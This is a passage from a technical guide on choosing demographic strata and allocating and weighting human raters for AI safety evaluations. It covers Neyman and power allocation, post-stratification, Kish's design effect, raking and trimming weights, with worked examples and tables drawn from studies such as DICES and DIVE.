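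Much of this dispute comes from judging group differences by two different standards. A difference too small to help predict one person's answer can still bias an estimate from an unbalanced pool of raters. Poor prediction of individuals is therefore weak evidence against using demographic strata, but it is good evidence that stratification will only slightly reduce the number of ratings needed.

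The share of variance a model explains can mislead about how far social groups differ in their ratings. When Homan and colleagues added demographic traits and the phase of data collection to their model, that share rose only from 0.588 to 0.604. But the simpler model already had a separate baseline for every rater, which includes whatever the members of a group have in common, so a small rise would be expected even if the groups differed a good deal. The traits and the phase by themselves account for 0.281 of the variance, but that figure overstates the role of demographics because the phases used different conversations and raters.

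Some evidence suggests that groups agree on average. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between two actions in 2,262 everyday dilemmas. One action in each showed a trait such as empathy and the other did not. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Age groups differed by at most 6 points on empathy, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41% of the time.

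These figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which the researchers varied so that the empathetic action was sometimes the better choice and sometimes the worse one. If women preferred it more often than men in some dilemmas and less often in others, the differences would cancel out in the average. The dilemmas also concern personal advice, such as whether to admit fear to one's staff, rather than whether an output is harmful. The result therefore gives developers little reason to drop strata for safety ratings.

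### Small average differences and large ones on particular items

Suppose two groups of equal size rate many items. On half the items, 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would flag the item, and on the other half the rates are reversed. Both groups have an average flag rate of 40%, so a comparison of averages finds nothing, yet they differ by 20 points on every item. In general,

average squared gap = (average gap)² + variance of the gap across items.

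A developer needs the left-hand side to know how much stratification would help item by item. Comparing overall flag rates gives only the first term on the right.

Black and White raters differed widely on one DICES conversation, in which the user proposed looking for a lynching tree and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. According to Homan and colleagues, 70% of the 23 Black raters flagged it, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The history of lynching in the United States is an obvious explanation. However, the team chose this conversation as an illustration, and with groups this small, a few of the 350 conversations would show a 34-point gap by chance alone. The gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so its true size could plausibly be from about 7 to 60 points.

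The type of content matters in DIVE too. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images that one side would usually flag and the other would usually pass. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, such as stereotypes, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each usually flag 24 to 28 (about 5% or 6%) that the remaining raters would usually pass. Those few images could include the harms that a developer wants to find. Age groups differed little on sexual and violent images, but Gen Z raters flagged more cases of bias than the older groups did.

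The best strata may differ by topic. Ethnicity seems a sensible choice for images that might contain stereotypes, but it may hardly matter for questions about word meanings. A developer can find out by running a pilot in which several groups rate the same items, as long as the groups are compared within each topic before the results are averaged across topics.

### Groups that use a rating scale differently

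People can perceive the same harm and still choose different numbers. Suppose that two groups both consider 20% of images unsafe. One group gives unsafe images a 4 and all others a 0, averaging 0.8, while the other avoids the ends of the scale and uses 3 and 1, averaging 1.4. The averages suggest a large disagreement, but if the developer counts every score of 2 or more as a flag, both groups flag the same 20%. The first group would also look more divided, with a variance of 2.56 compared with 0.64, which would affect any allocation that depends on the spread of ratings.

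*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of how a group uses a safety rating scale. The first measures whether a reference, such as trained raters, is more likely to consider an item unsafe with each step up in the group's score. The second measures whether the group generally scores unsafe items higher than safe ones. A group can do well on the second measure even if the finer steps in its scores carry little information.

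In DIVE, when trained raters supplied the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on the fine steps of the severity scale but separated safe from unsafe images about as well as the others. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that trained raters had called unsafe did not consistently rise. Replacing the scale with a yes-or-no flag might therefore lose little information from these groups, and a developer should be cautious about treating their 3 as more severe than their 1.

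The result changed when Mishra and colleagues instead compared each group with the rest of the crowd. Black groups then scored lowest on both measures. Black raters may see harms that most of the crowd does not, so these scores don't show that they use the scale badly. The measures cannot fully separate a habit of choosing certain numbers from a real difference in perception. To help distinguish the two, a developer could ask every group to score a few invented items with clearly described levels of harm, and collect written reasons for some of the other ratings.

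### How quickly the cells multiply

The results for South and East Asian women support crossing traits, but each added trait multiplies the number of cells. Two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups make 30 cells. Adding three levels of education and three of political leaning makes 270, and a developer would need 5,400 people to have 20 raters in each.

Small cells produce large differences by chance. The 104 raters in DICES-350 fall into 28 combinations of ethnicity, gender and age, with fewer than four people per cell on average. Even if group membership had no effect, the cell averages for a single item would appear to explain about 27 ÷ 103, or 26%, of the variance. With only the five ethnic groups, the figure would be about 4%. In general, the share expected by chance is the number of cells minus one, divided by the number of raters minus one. Before splitting a pool further,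 a developer should subtract this from the share of variance that appears to lie between groups.

Estimates are even less certain for rare groups. Homan and colleagues had only ten Indigenous raters, whose estimated probability of flagging a conversation rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely to flag a conversation as White raters (95% interval 0.79 to 15.71). These results are a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but ten raters are far too few to base an allocation on.

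DIVE shows that a developer can use narrow combinations of social groups to recruit a balanced pool and broader groups to report results for single items. Each of its 30 combinations supplied about one rating per image, too few to estimate that combination's view of the image, but each ethnic group supplied about six and each gender about sixteen. Balancing the combinations also keeps age differences from distorting comparisons between ethnic groups.

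Merging cells with similar ratings loses little precision. If the developer in the three-group example merges B and C, the new group has 20% of the population and a flag rate of 35%. The between-group variance falls only from 0.0115 to 0.0100, so proportional stratification still removes about 8% of the total variance. The merger would be a bad choice for a developer that wants to know what C thinks, because it averages C's 50% flag rate with B's lower one.

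### Attitudes as strata

If demographic traits matter mainly because they are associated with people's views, a developer could ask about those views directly. In the four datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, raters' attitudes, such as whether they consider hate speech a problem, played a strong role in their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* cites another study in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographic traits. Maurer and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that more conservative raters judged anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but posts in African American English more toxic.

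The main obstacle to stratifying by attitude is finding the population shares. Censuses record age and sex but not whether people consider online abuse a serious problem, so a developer would have to rely on an opinion survey with nearly the same question wording. An error in the assumed share biases the estimate. Suppose 30% of a population holds a strict attitude, and that 40% of these people and 10% of everyone else would flag an item. The true flag rate is 19%, but if the developer believes that 40% hold the attitude, the expected estimate is 22%. With correct shares, proportional stratification would have removed about 12% of the variance, lowering the standard error for 1,000 ratings from 1.24 to 1.16 points. The 3-point bias is far larger than this 0.08-point improvement.

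Raters can also misreport their attitudes more easily than their age, particularly if they suspect that certain answers will get them more work, and their attitudes can change after a news event or weeks of reading abusive messages. Demographic strata with reliable population shares are safer for estimating what a population thinks, and an attitude is worth adding only where a good recent survey measures it. The shares matter much less for finding harms, because the developer wants raters who notice different things. For this purpose, a short questionnaire about attitudes and experience may guide recruitment better than another demographic quota.

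## Dividing a fixed budget among the groups

After choosing the strata, the developer has to decide how many ratings to buy from each. The problem has an exact solution if there is one item, one target quantity and a known spread of ratings in each stratum. In the case considered first, the target is the population's flag rate and every rating costs the same.

### The smallest variance for a given number of ratings

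The variance of the stratified estimate is Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ nₕ, where the nₕ must add up to n. One extra rating from group h lowers that group's term by about Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ nₕ². Under proportional allocation in the three-group example, an extra rating lowers the variance by 0.00000009 if it comes from A and by 0.00000025 if it comes from C, so moving a rating from A to C reduces the variance.

Such moves stop helping only when an extra rating is worth the same in every group. Then WₕSₕ ÷ nₕ is also the same in every group, so nₕ is proportional to WₕSₕ. Write Q for the sum of WₕSₕ over all groups. Since the numbers add up to n,

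nₕ = n × WₕSₕ ÷ Q.

This is *Neyman allocation*: each group's ratings are in proportion to its share of the population times its standard deviation. To confirm that it gives the minimum, rewrite the variance of any allocation as

Σ Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ nₕ = Q² ÷ n + Σ nₕ × (WₕSₕ ÷ nₕ − Q ÷ n)².

Expanding the square on the right gives the left-hand side. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only under Neyman allocation, so the smallest possible variance is Q² ÷ n.

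The rule is named after Neyman, who split the variance in much the same way in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) and showed that the only part depending on the sample sizes can be reduced to zero. He used the idea in a survey of Polish workers, where it seemed unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from an area with 60% workers as from one with 5%. According to *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, Tschuprow had already published the rule in 1923, and Gram had anticipated it in 1883.

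### Five allocations of 1,000 ratings

In the three-group example, the standard deviations are 0.30 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.50 for C. Multiplying these by the population shares gives 0.240, 0.069 and 0.025, so A gets about 72% of the ratings. The table compares this with proportional allocation, equal allocation and two compromises between them. *Square-root allocation* gives each group ratings in proportion to the square root of its population share. The other gives each group three quarters of the ratings it would get under proportional allocation plus a quarter of those it would get under equal allocation.

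| Allocation | A | B | C | Standard error, whole population | Standard error, group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 800 | 150 | 50 | 0.0108 | 0.071 |
| Neyman | 719 | 206 | 75 | 0.0106 | 0.058 |
| ¾ proportional, ¼ equal | 683 | 196 | 121 | 0.0107 | 0.045 |
| Square root | 594 | 257 | 149 | 0.0109 | 0.041 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 0.0137 | 0.027 |

Neyman allocation necessarily has the lowest variance of the five for the whole population, but its variance is only 4% below that of proportional allocation. The difference equals Σ Wₕ(Sₕ − Q)² ÷ n, which measures how much the standard deviations differ between groups. For yes-or-no ratings, they usually differ little. A group's standard deviation ranges only from 0.4, when 20% or 80% of the group would flag an item, to 0.5, when half would.

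The exception is an item that divides a small group but that almost everyone else would pass. If 1% of A and B would flag an item and 50% of C would, Neyman allocation takes 209 ratings from C and cuts the variance by about 35% compared with proportional allocation. Some safety items probably look like this, but the developer would have to know which ones before buying the ratings.

The same formula assigns few ratings to a group whose members agree. If 95% of C would flag the item in the example, C's standard deviation falls to 0.22 and its number of ratings to 34, fewer than under proportional allocation. This is reasonable for estimating the overall rate, because a few ratings can establish that C is nearly unanimous, but it is a poor way to treat a group that sees serious harm. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which develops a version of the rule for evaluating models, warns that optimising a single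 average can leave little budget for low-variance or small groups that matter for fairness or safety.

A *compromise allocation* between proportional and equal improves the small group's estimate far more. Compared with proportional allocation, square-root allocation triples the number of raters from C, cuts the standard error of C's flag rate from 7.1 to 4.1 points, and raises the variance of the overall estimate by about 3%. The three-quarters mixture reduces both C's standard error and the overall variance relative to proportional allocation.

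These compromises add so little variance to the estimate of the overall rate partly because A, the largest group, is also the most united. On an item that divides all three groups equally, square-root allocation has 18% more variance than proportional allocation, the mixture 7% more, and equal allocation almost 100% more. An 18% increase in variance makes the standard error only 9% larger, which many developers would accept for a usable estimate of C's opinion. Equal allocation is much harder to justify if the overall rate matters at all.

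### How precise the allocation has to be

Small departures from the optimal allocation raise the variance only slightly. Let gₕ be the gap between a group's actual number of ratings, nₕ, and its Neyman number, as a fraction of nₕ. The variance exceeds its minimum by the fraction Σ (nₕ ÷ n) × gₕ², where n is the total number of ratings. If every group is off by 20%, the variance is 4% too high. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that there is a similar flat region around the best blend of proportional and Neyman allocation.

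Rounding to whole people therefore hardly matters, although an exact method exists. The blog post *Neyman Allocation, only exact* reports that Tommy Wright, formerly of the US Census Bureau, showed that the whole-number problem is mathematically the same as dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The procedure the United States uses to divide the seats also gives the exact Neyman allocation.

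A bad guess about the spread is more serious than rounding. Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, simulated 1,500 samples under each of several allocations, with each sample containing 112 of the 9,815 apartments for sale in 14 Finnish areas. They wanted to estimate prices but planned the allocations using floor area, since a real survey would also need a stand-in. Neyman allocation did no better than nearly proportional allocation, with a typical error of 6.07% against 5.97% for the total price of all the apartments. The difference is tiny, and the estimates came from a statistical model rather than the simple stratified formula, so this is not a clean test.

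Two recent papers on evaluating AI systems are consistent with this. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses scores from automatic graders to predict where human judgements will vary, and finds that these predictions improve the allocation when they track the real variation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) allocates a budget for labelling test questions, which it sorts into strata by a smaller model's uncertainty. Equal and proportional allocation, which ignore spread, each reduced mean squared error by about 9% compared with uniform sampling. The spreads of these sets of questions can differ much more than those of social groups answering yes or no to the same item. A developer without a pilot would do well to start near proportional allocation and adjust as ratings arrive.

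### When ratings from one group cost more

Ratings from a small group often cost more because its members are harder to find. If group C makes up 5% of the people who answer a recruitment notice, the developer has to screen about 20 people to find one member. At 15 cents per screening, that adds $3 to a rating that would otherwise cost $1.

Write cₕ for the cost of a rating from group h, and suppose the developer has a fixed sum of money rather than a fixed number of ratings. What now has to be equal across groups is the reduction in variance per dollar, Wₕ²Sₕ² ÷ (cₕnₕ²). Taking square roots gives

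nₕ proportional to WₕSₕ ÷ √cₕ.

If the price is $4 for C and $1 for the other groups, a budget of $1,150 buys exactly the proportional allocation of 800, 150 and 50. Under the rule, the same budget buys about 769, 220 and 40, which lowers the overall variance by 3.5%. However, the standard error of C's flag rate rises from 7.1 to 7.9 points, whereas a compromise allocation would lower it.

*Neyman Allocation, only exact* mistakenly prints the rule with cₕ in place of √cₕ. The square root appears in the cost formula that Molefe and Clark (2015) derived in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) also reaches a square-root rule when it divides a budget among survey questions that differ in cost and importance.

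The mistake is easy to make and has a curious consequence. Suppose the developer divides WₕSₕ by cₕᵃ, where a is 0 to ignore costs, ½ for the correct rule and 1 for the mistaken one. The variance multiplied by the budget is then

(Σ WₕSₕcₕᵃ) × (Σ WₕSₕcₕ¹⁻ᵃ).

Replacing a by 1 − a only swaps the two brackets, so dividing by the full cost is exactly as bad for the overall estimate as ignoring cost. In the example, both give about 6% more variance than the correct rule, slightly worse than proportional allocation. But a developer who ignores cost takes about 70 ratings from group C, while one who divides by the full cost takes about 21, which gives a standard error of 11 points for that group.

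Much of the cost difference can disappear when each rater judges many items. The $3 spent on finding a member of C is spent only once, so it adds 3 cents per rating if that person rates 100 items. The formula should therefore use the average cost per rating over the whole project, which is usually lower than the cost of the first rating.

### Power allocation

Square-root allocation is a type of *power allocation*, which M. D. Bankier proposed in 1988 for surveys that have to produce estimates for both a country and its regions. In the simple form that Molefe and Clark use, nₕ is proportional to Wₕᵖ. The exponent p controls how strongly a group's size affects its number of raters. A value of 1 gives proportional allocation, ½ gives square-root allocation and 0 gives equal allocation. In the three-group example, C gets 50 raters when p is 1, 89 when p is ¾ and 149 when p is ½.

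In Bankier's original rule, as Keto and Pahkinen give it, the sample from each area is proportional to the area's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) times a power of the area's size. This suits quantities such as sales or income, where the same absolute error matters more in an area with a small average.

The second factor is a problem for yes-or-no ratings because the coefficient of variation depends on which answer the developer counts. With an exponent of 0, only the coefficient of variation matters. If the developer counts flags, the rule allocates 543 raters to A, 276 to B and 181 to C. If the developer counts passes, it allocates 168, 329 and 503. The opinions are identical in both cases, so the simple form is safer for flags.

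### Weighing each group against the whole

Choosing an exponent by feel leaves open what the compromise is meant to achieve. Longford (2006), in *Sample Size Calculation for Small-Area Estimation*, makes the aim explicit. Each area gets a priority Pₕ and the national estimate gets a priority G, and the best design minimises

Σ Pₕ × (variance for group h) + G × P × (variance for the whole population),

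where P is the sum of the group priorities. Substituting the formulas for the two variances turns this into Σ (Pₕ + G × P × Wₕ²) × Sₕ² ÷ nₕ. It has the same form as the expression that led to Neyman allocation, so the answer follows at once:

nₕ proportional to Sₕ × √(Pₕ + G × P × Wₕ²).

With equal priorities for A, B and C, 1,000 ratings divide as follows.

| G | A | B | C | Standard error, whole population | Standard error, group C |
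|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 364 | 397 | 0.0160 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 548 | 241 | 211 | 0.0113 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 683 | 209 | 108 | 0.0106 | 0.048 |

Raising G from 0 to 10 removes most of the avoidable error in the overall estimate, and raising it further to 100 removes little more. Longford found the same pattern when planning a survey of 10,000 people in the 26 cantons of Switzerland, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. With equal samples of about 385 per canton, the standard error of the national estimate was 0.143, compared with 0.100 under proportional allocation. A proportional survey of half the size would have been roughly as precise as the equal samples. Giving the national estimate a small priority recovered much of the lost precision.

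The formula does not determine the priorities. Longford concedes that people find it hard to agree on them, and suggests showing the survey's managers the designs that result from a range of values. This seems the right approach for rater allocation, because a manager will find it hard to say whether G should be 10 or 100, but can choose between a standard error of 3.4 and one of 4.8 points for group C.

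### Why an optimum can leave out the smallest groups

So far each group's estimate has come only from its own raters. The variance of that estimate grows without limit as the number of raters approaches zero, so an optimal allocation must include some raters from every group that is given any weight. A *composite estimator* removes this requirement by mixing the group's own average with the average of the whole population, relying more on the population average when the group's sample is small. Statisticians use it because it reduces the average error when groups resemble one another.

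Longford's formula for composite estimators can give the smallest cantons a negative sample size when the national estimate has no priority and smaller cantons have less priority than larger ones, so in practice nobody there is interviewed. Under this formula, the national average is a good enough estimate for a low-priority canton, and an extra interview is more valuable in Zürich. Molefe (2022), in *Optimal allocation for equal probability two-stage design*, notes that several later studies also found optimal allocations that sometimes left out the smallest areas.

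For safety ratings, such a result could be disastrous. If the developer takes no raters from C, the composite estimate of C's flag rate is the population's 15%, although the true rate is 50%. In the Finnish simulation, Keto and Pahkinen's model-based allocation took no apartments from the two smallest areas but estimated their prices well, because their average prices were close to the overall average. In Helsinki, where apartments cost more than three times the average, it took seven apartments and had a typical error of 23%, compared with 13% for an allocation that took 21. Relying on the overall average works badly for an unusual group, and the developer usually learns that a group is unusual by asking its members.

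Neyman had a similar worry in 1934. He thought it was not always advisable to leave out areas where workers were scarce, partly because family life there might be very different.

Simple remedies worsen the overall result only slightly. Molefe and Clark reran the Swiss example with a limit of 8% on the relative error in each canton, which required at least 113 people per canton. Without the limit, the largest error had been 15.6% when large cantons had by far the highest priority. Imposing the limit in that case worsened the overall objective by only about 4%, and with more even priorities the loss was 1.4% or less. They also found that a power allocation with a well-chosen exponent did almost exactly as well as the optimum. A developer can therefore use a power allocation with a minimum for each group instead of the more complicated optimisation.

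### Many items and one pool of raters

In a real project the same raters judge many items, and the best allocation differs from item to item. Suppose that 50% of A and only 10% of B and C would flag a second item. Neyman allocation for this item assigns 869 raters to A, 98 to B and 33 to C, compared with 719, 206 and 75 for the first. If the developer uses the first item's allocation for both, the variance is 4% lower than under proportional allocation on the first item but 8% higher on the second.

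Neyman advised sampling in proportion to stratum size when a survey covers many unrelated questions or its designers do not yet know the questions, because a wrong adjustment to the allocation can then do more harm than good.

The developer can get a single allocation by minimising the average variance over all items, which means replacing Sₕ² in the formula with its average over the items. For the two items here, this gives 807, 142 and 51, almost the same as proportional allocation. If no group is consistently more divided than the others, the differences in spread average out. Neyman allocation is therefore worth the effort mainly for a batch of similar items on which the developer expects the same group to be divided each time.

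An average can hide a very poor estimate for one item or group. An alternative is to set a precision limit for every estimate that matters and find the cheapest allocation that meets them all. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) does this for the strata and the population together, using Canadian retail data.

*More with Less* (Tam, 2026) shows how much the required sample size can differ between variables. Tam simulated a population of a million people in 100 strata and ten regions, and allowed a standard error of at most 3% of the estimate nationally and 8% in each region. To meet the national limits alone, Neyman allocation needed 198 people for hours worked, 768 for employment and 68,697 for unemployment. Taking the largest number that any variable needs in each stratum, a common shortcut, also required 68,697 people, but the error for unemployment in the worst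 region was still 13.5%. Bethel's 1989 algorithm, which minimizes cost while meeting every limit at once, needed 91,308.

Estimating unemployment takes such a large sample because only about 4% of Tam's population is unemployed and his limits on the standard error are relative to the estimate. Rarely flagged items have the same problem. If 4% of people would flag an item, a standard error of 3% of that figure, or 0.12 percentage points, takes about 27,000 ratings from a simple random sample. A standard error of 1 point takes 384. Developers should normally state limits for flag rates in percentage points, unless they need to distinguish 4% from 4.5%.

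Tam then cut the sample to 18,262 with a statistical model that shares information between regions. This large saving depends on the same sharing that makes composite estimates risky for unusual groups. In one simulated sample, the largest error for unemployment came from a region that differed from the general pattern.

### Setting a minimum for each group

The simplest protection for a small group is a minimum number of raters. To estimate its flag rate with a standard error of at most e, the developer needs

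nₕ at least Sₕ² ÷ e².

| Required standard error | Raters needed if 50% would flag | Raters needed if 10% would flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 9 |
| 5 points | 100 | 36 |
| 3 points | 278 | 100 |
| 2 points | 625 | 225 |

Planning with a flag rate of 50% is prudent because the actual rate is unknown beforehand. The group's share of the population does not appear in the formula, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs as many raters as one that makes up half. The ethnic groups in DICES-350 have 13 to 25 raters each, which gives standard errors of 10 to 14 percentage points when half of a group flags a conversation.

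After setting aside the minimum, the developer divides the remaining ratings using the Neyman formula. In the three-group example, a limit of 5 points for C reserves 100 ratings and leaves 700 for A and 200 for B. The overall variance is less than 1% above the smallest possible and below that of proportional allocation. Tightening the limit to 3 points reserves 278 ratings for C and makes the overall variance 16% higher than under proportional allocation.

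Minimums can use up the budget when there are many groups. With ten groups, a minimum of 100 raters each takes the whole budget of 1,000 and results in equal allocation. The developer then has to accept less precision, merge some groups or find more money. A group may also have too few available raters. If the pool contains only 60 members of C, the developer can recruit all of them and divide the other 940 ratings between A and B, but the standard error for C on an evenly split item will be about 6.5 points regardless of the remaining budget.

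## Weighting ratings when the rater pool does not match the population

Developers seldom end up with the mix of raters they planned. Some groups are scarce in the rater pool, and quality checks may remove more people from one group than from another. A developer may also deliberately recruit extra members of small groups, as under a compromise allocation. A plain average of the ratings then reflects the mix of raters rather than the population, but the developer can correct for this by giving more weight to ratings from underrepresented groups.

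### Post-stratification

A group's *post-stratification weight* is its share of the population divided by its share of the ratings. If the developer in the three-group example collects equal numbers of ratings from A, B and C, the weights are as follows.

| Group | Share of the population | Share of the ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 33.3% | 2.40 |
| B | 15% | 33.3% | 0.45 |
| C | 5% | 33.3% | 0.15 |

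Without weights, the expected estimate is 30%, twice the true flag rate. With weights, a rating from A counts 16 times as much as one from C, and the expected estimate is 15%. The weighted estimate equals the stratified mean. A developer who post-stratifies can sort raters into groups after the ratings arrive, without having controlled how many came from each group.

Not controlling the group sizes adds little variance when the sample is large. If the developer draws 1,000 people at random from the whole population, the variance is only about 0.4% higher than if the group sizes were fixed in proportion to the population. With 50 people, it is about 7% higher, and there is an 8% chance that the sample includes nobody from C, leaving no ratings from that group to weight.

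Weighting on a trait removes bias only if the trait is related both to who takes part and to how people rate. If men and women would flag an item equally often, weighting to correct a surplus of women adds variance and leaves the expected estimate unchanged. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), which uses such weights in model training, therefore recommends choosing the traits from social science research before recruiting raters.

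### Kish's design effect

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under the design used, divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of ratings a simple random sample would need to give an equally precise estimate.

The statistician Leslie Kish found a shortcut that needs only the weights. Write wᵢ for the weight of rating i. The weighted mean is Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. If the ratings are independent and all have the same variance S², the variance of the weighted mean is S² × Σwᵢ² ÷ (Σwᵢ)². Dividing this by S² ÷ n, the variance for a simple random sample, gives

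n × Σwᵢ² ÷ (Σwᵢ)².

This is the mean of the squared weights divided by the square of the mean weight. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance of the weights, so

Kish's design effect = 1 + (coefficient of variation of the weights)².

When each of the three groups supplies a third of the 1,000 ratings, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is (2.40² + 0.45² + 0.15²) ÷ 3 = 1.995. The effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 1.995, or about 501, so weighting appears to waste about half the ratings.

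Kish's formula overstates the loss of precision here because it assumes that ratings vary equally within every group. The stratified formula gives a variance of 0.000189 for equal thirds and 0.000116 for proportional allocation, a ratio of 1.63 rather than Kish's 1.995. Group A gets far fewer ratings under equal thirds than under proportional allocation, but its members agree with each other the most, so its average stays fairly precise. Compared with a simple random sample, which lacks the benefit of stratification, the ratio is only 1.48. This is the design effect as defined above, and it gives an effective sample size of about 675.

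The shortcut can also underestimate the variance. If 50% of A and 10% of each of B and C would flag an item, splitting the ratings equally among the three groups gives 2.23 times the variance of proportional allocation, because A, the group that loses ratings, is now the most divided.

*Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations guide to household surveys, gives similar examples. In one, two regions contain 80% and 20% of a population but supply equal samples, and Kish's design effect is 1.36.

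| Share with the trait, large region | Share with the trait, small region | Variance relative to proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1.43 |
| 80% | 50% | 1.26 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.92 |

Kalton and colleagues consider the shortcut adequate for most planning, and the top two rows support that view. The bottom row resembles a safety item that most people would pass but a small group is divided on. In that row, equal samples give more precise estimates than proportional ones. Kish's formula cannot show this because its value is never below 1.

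*Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025), the guide to a statistical software package, contains a more extreme failure of Kish's formula. Zipf and Valliant drew 50 mental health organisations to estimate total spending, giving those with more beds a higher chance of selection. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, equivalent to a simple random sample of 8. A formula that accounts for the link between beds and spending gave 0.71, equivalent to a sample of 70.

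*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that Kish meant his formula for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. The formula therefore suits a pool that happens to contain too many young people better than an allocation chosen to suit the spread of opinion. A developer can use Kish's formula for a quick check before collecting any ratings, and the stratified formula once a pilot has measured the spread. Both formulas assume that ratings are independent, which is false when one person rates many items and the developer averages across them.

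### Raking several traits at once

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination of those traits, but a developer may know only the shares for each trait separately. *Raking* requires only these separate shares. It adjusts the weights to match the shares for one trait, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

Suppose half of a population are women and 40% are under 40. A pool of 1,000 raters contains 400 younger women, 200 older women, 200 younger men and 200 older men, so 60% are women and 60% are under 40. To match the population by sex, the developer multiplies the women's weights by 0.83 and the men's by 1.25. Younger people now have 58% of the total weight, so the developer multiplies their weights by 0.69 and older people's by 1.44. This lowers the women's share to 47%, so the developer adjusts for sex again.

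| Group | Raters in the pool | Weighted number after raking | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 400 | 241 | 0.60 |
| Older women | 200 | 259 | 1.29 |
| Younger men | 200 | 159 | 0.80 |
| Older men | 200 | 341 | 1.71 |

Raking preserves the pool's association between traits. In this pool, women are more likely than men to be young, even after raking. If age and sex are unrelated in the population, younger women should have 20% of the weight, but raking gives them 24%. Suppose 50% of them and 20% of everyone else would flag an item. The true rate is 26%, while the raked estimate is about 27.2%. This error matters most for the combinations of traits that stood out in DICES, such as ethnicity with gender. A developer that knows the population share of such a combination can add it as a raking target.

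Raking can also fail outright in small samples, because no weights can match a target for a group with no raters.

### Errors that weighting does not remove

The design effect measures only chance error. Weighting can also leave or introduce bias.

Wrong population shares are one source of bias, as in the earlier example of people with a strict attitude. To calculate this bias, multiply the error in each group's share by the group's flag rate, then sum over the groups. The bias is small when the groups have similar flag rates, but then weighting has little to correct.

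Misreported group membership mainly distorts the estimates for small groups. Suppose 2% of A claim to belong to C, perhaps because a study of C pays better. A is so much larger than C that these people make up 24% of those who claim to be in C. If they rate like the rest of A, C's estimated flag rate falls from 50% to about 40%, while the estimate for the whole population falls only from 15% to 14.5%. A developer can reduce the incentive to lie by asking about group membership before revealing which groups it needs, and can check for inconsistent answers by asking again later.

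The hardest problem is selection within groups, which occurs when the raters from a group differ from its other members. Suppose the people who take rating work are used to rough online language, so only 8% of the available members of A, 20% of B and 30% of C would flag the item. Even with correct group weights, the estimate is 10.9% instead of 15%. Every rater in a group has the same weight, so weighting by group cannot change the group's average. Weighting helps only if the developer can measure what makes these raters unusual and knows how common that trait is in the population.

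Surveys with known answers show how large such errors can be. In the Pew Research Center study *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) used more than 30,000 interviews with Americans who had volunteered for online panels. They compared the answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality government and other surveys.

| Adjustment | Average bias |
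|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, education and region | 7.6 points |
| The same traits plus political ones, best method | 6.0 points |

The three companies that supplied the respondents had already filled matching demographic quotas, which may partly explain why demographic weighting reduced the error so little. Even together, the quotas and weights left most of the error uncorrected. Raking on the larger set of traits gave an average bias of 6.3 points with both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews. The choice of traits mattered much more than the method, since more complicated techniques never improved on raking by more than 0.3 points on average.

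The bias was below 4 points for half of the questions, but 32 points for voting in the 2014 midterm election, 29 for volunteering and 20 for owning a tablet or e-reader. Weighting on political traits helped most with political questions, where it cut the average bias from 22.3 to 10.6 points, but it slightly worsened the results on personal finance.

None of these questions concerned AI outputs, and most asked about facts rather than opinions, so the numbers do not apply directly to rater pools. They are still relevant because people who join online panels differ from others of the same age, sex and education in how much they take part in public life and use technology. Both differences could plausibly affect what they find harmful. A developer could estimate the error for its own pool by including a few questions with known population answers, though a good match on those questions would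 not guarantee a good match on safety ratings.

### Trimming large weights

A few raters with very large weights can dominate an estimate. Suppose 1,000 ratings in the three-group example include 800 from A, 195 from B and 5 from C, so each rating from C has a weight of 10. The developer could *trim* this weight by capping it, or merge C with B. Kalton and colleagues suggest both remedies when weights substantially reduce precision. In the table, total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

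| Treatment of C's ratings | Expected estimate | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight of 10 | 15.0% | 1.49 points | 1.49 points |
| Weight capped at 7 | 14.5% | 1.27 points | 1.38 points |
| Weight capped at 5 | 14.1% | 1.16 points | 1.47 points |
| B and C merged | 14.1% | 1.07 points | 1.40 points |

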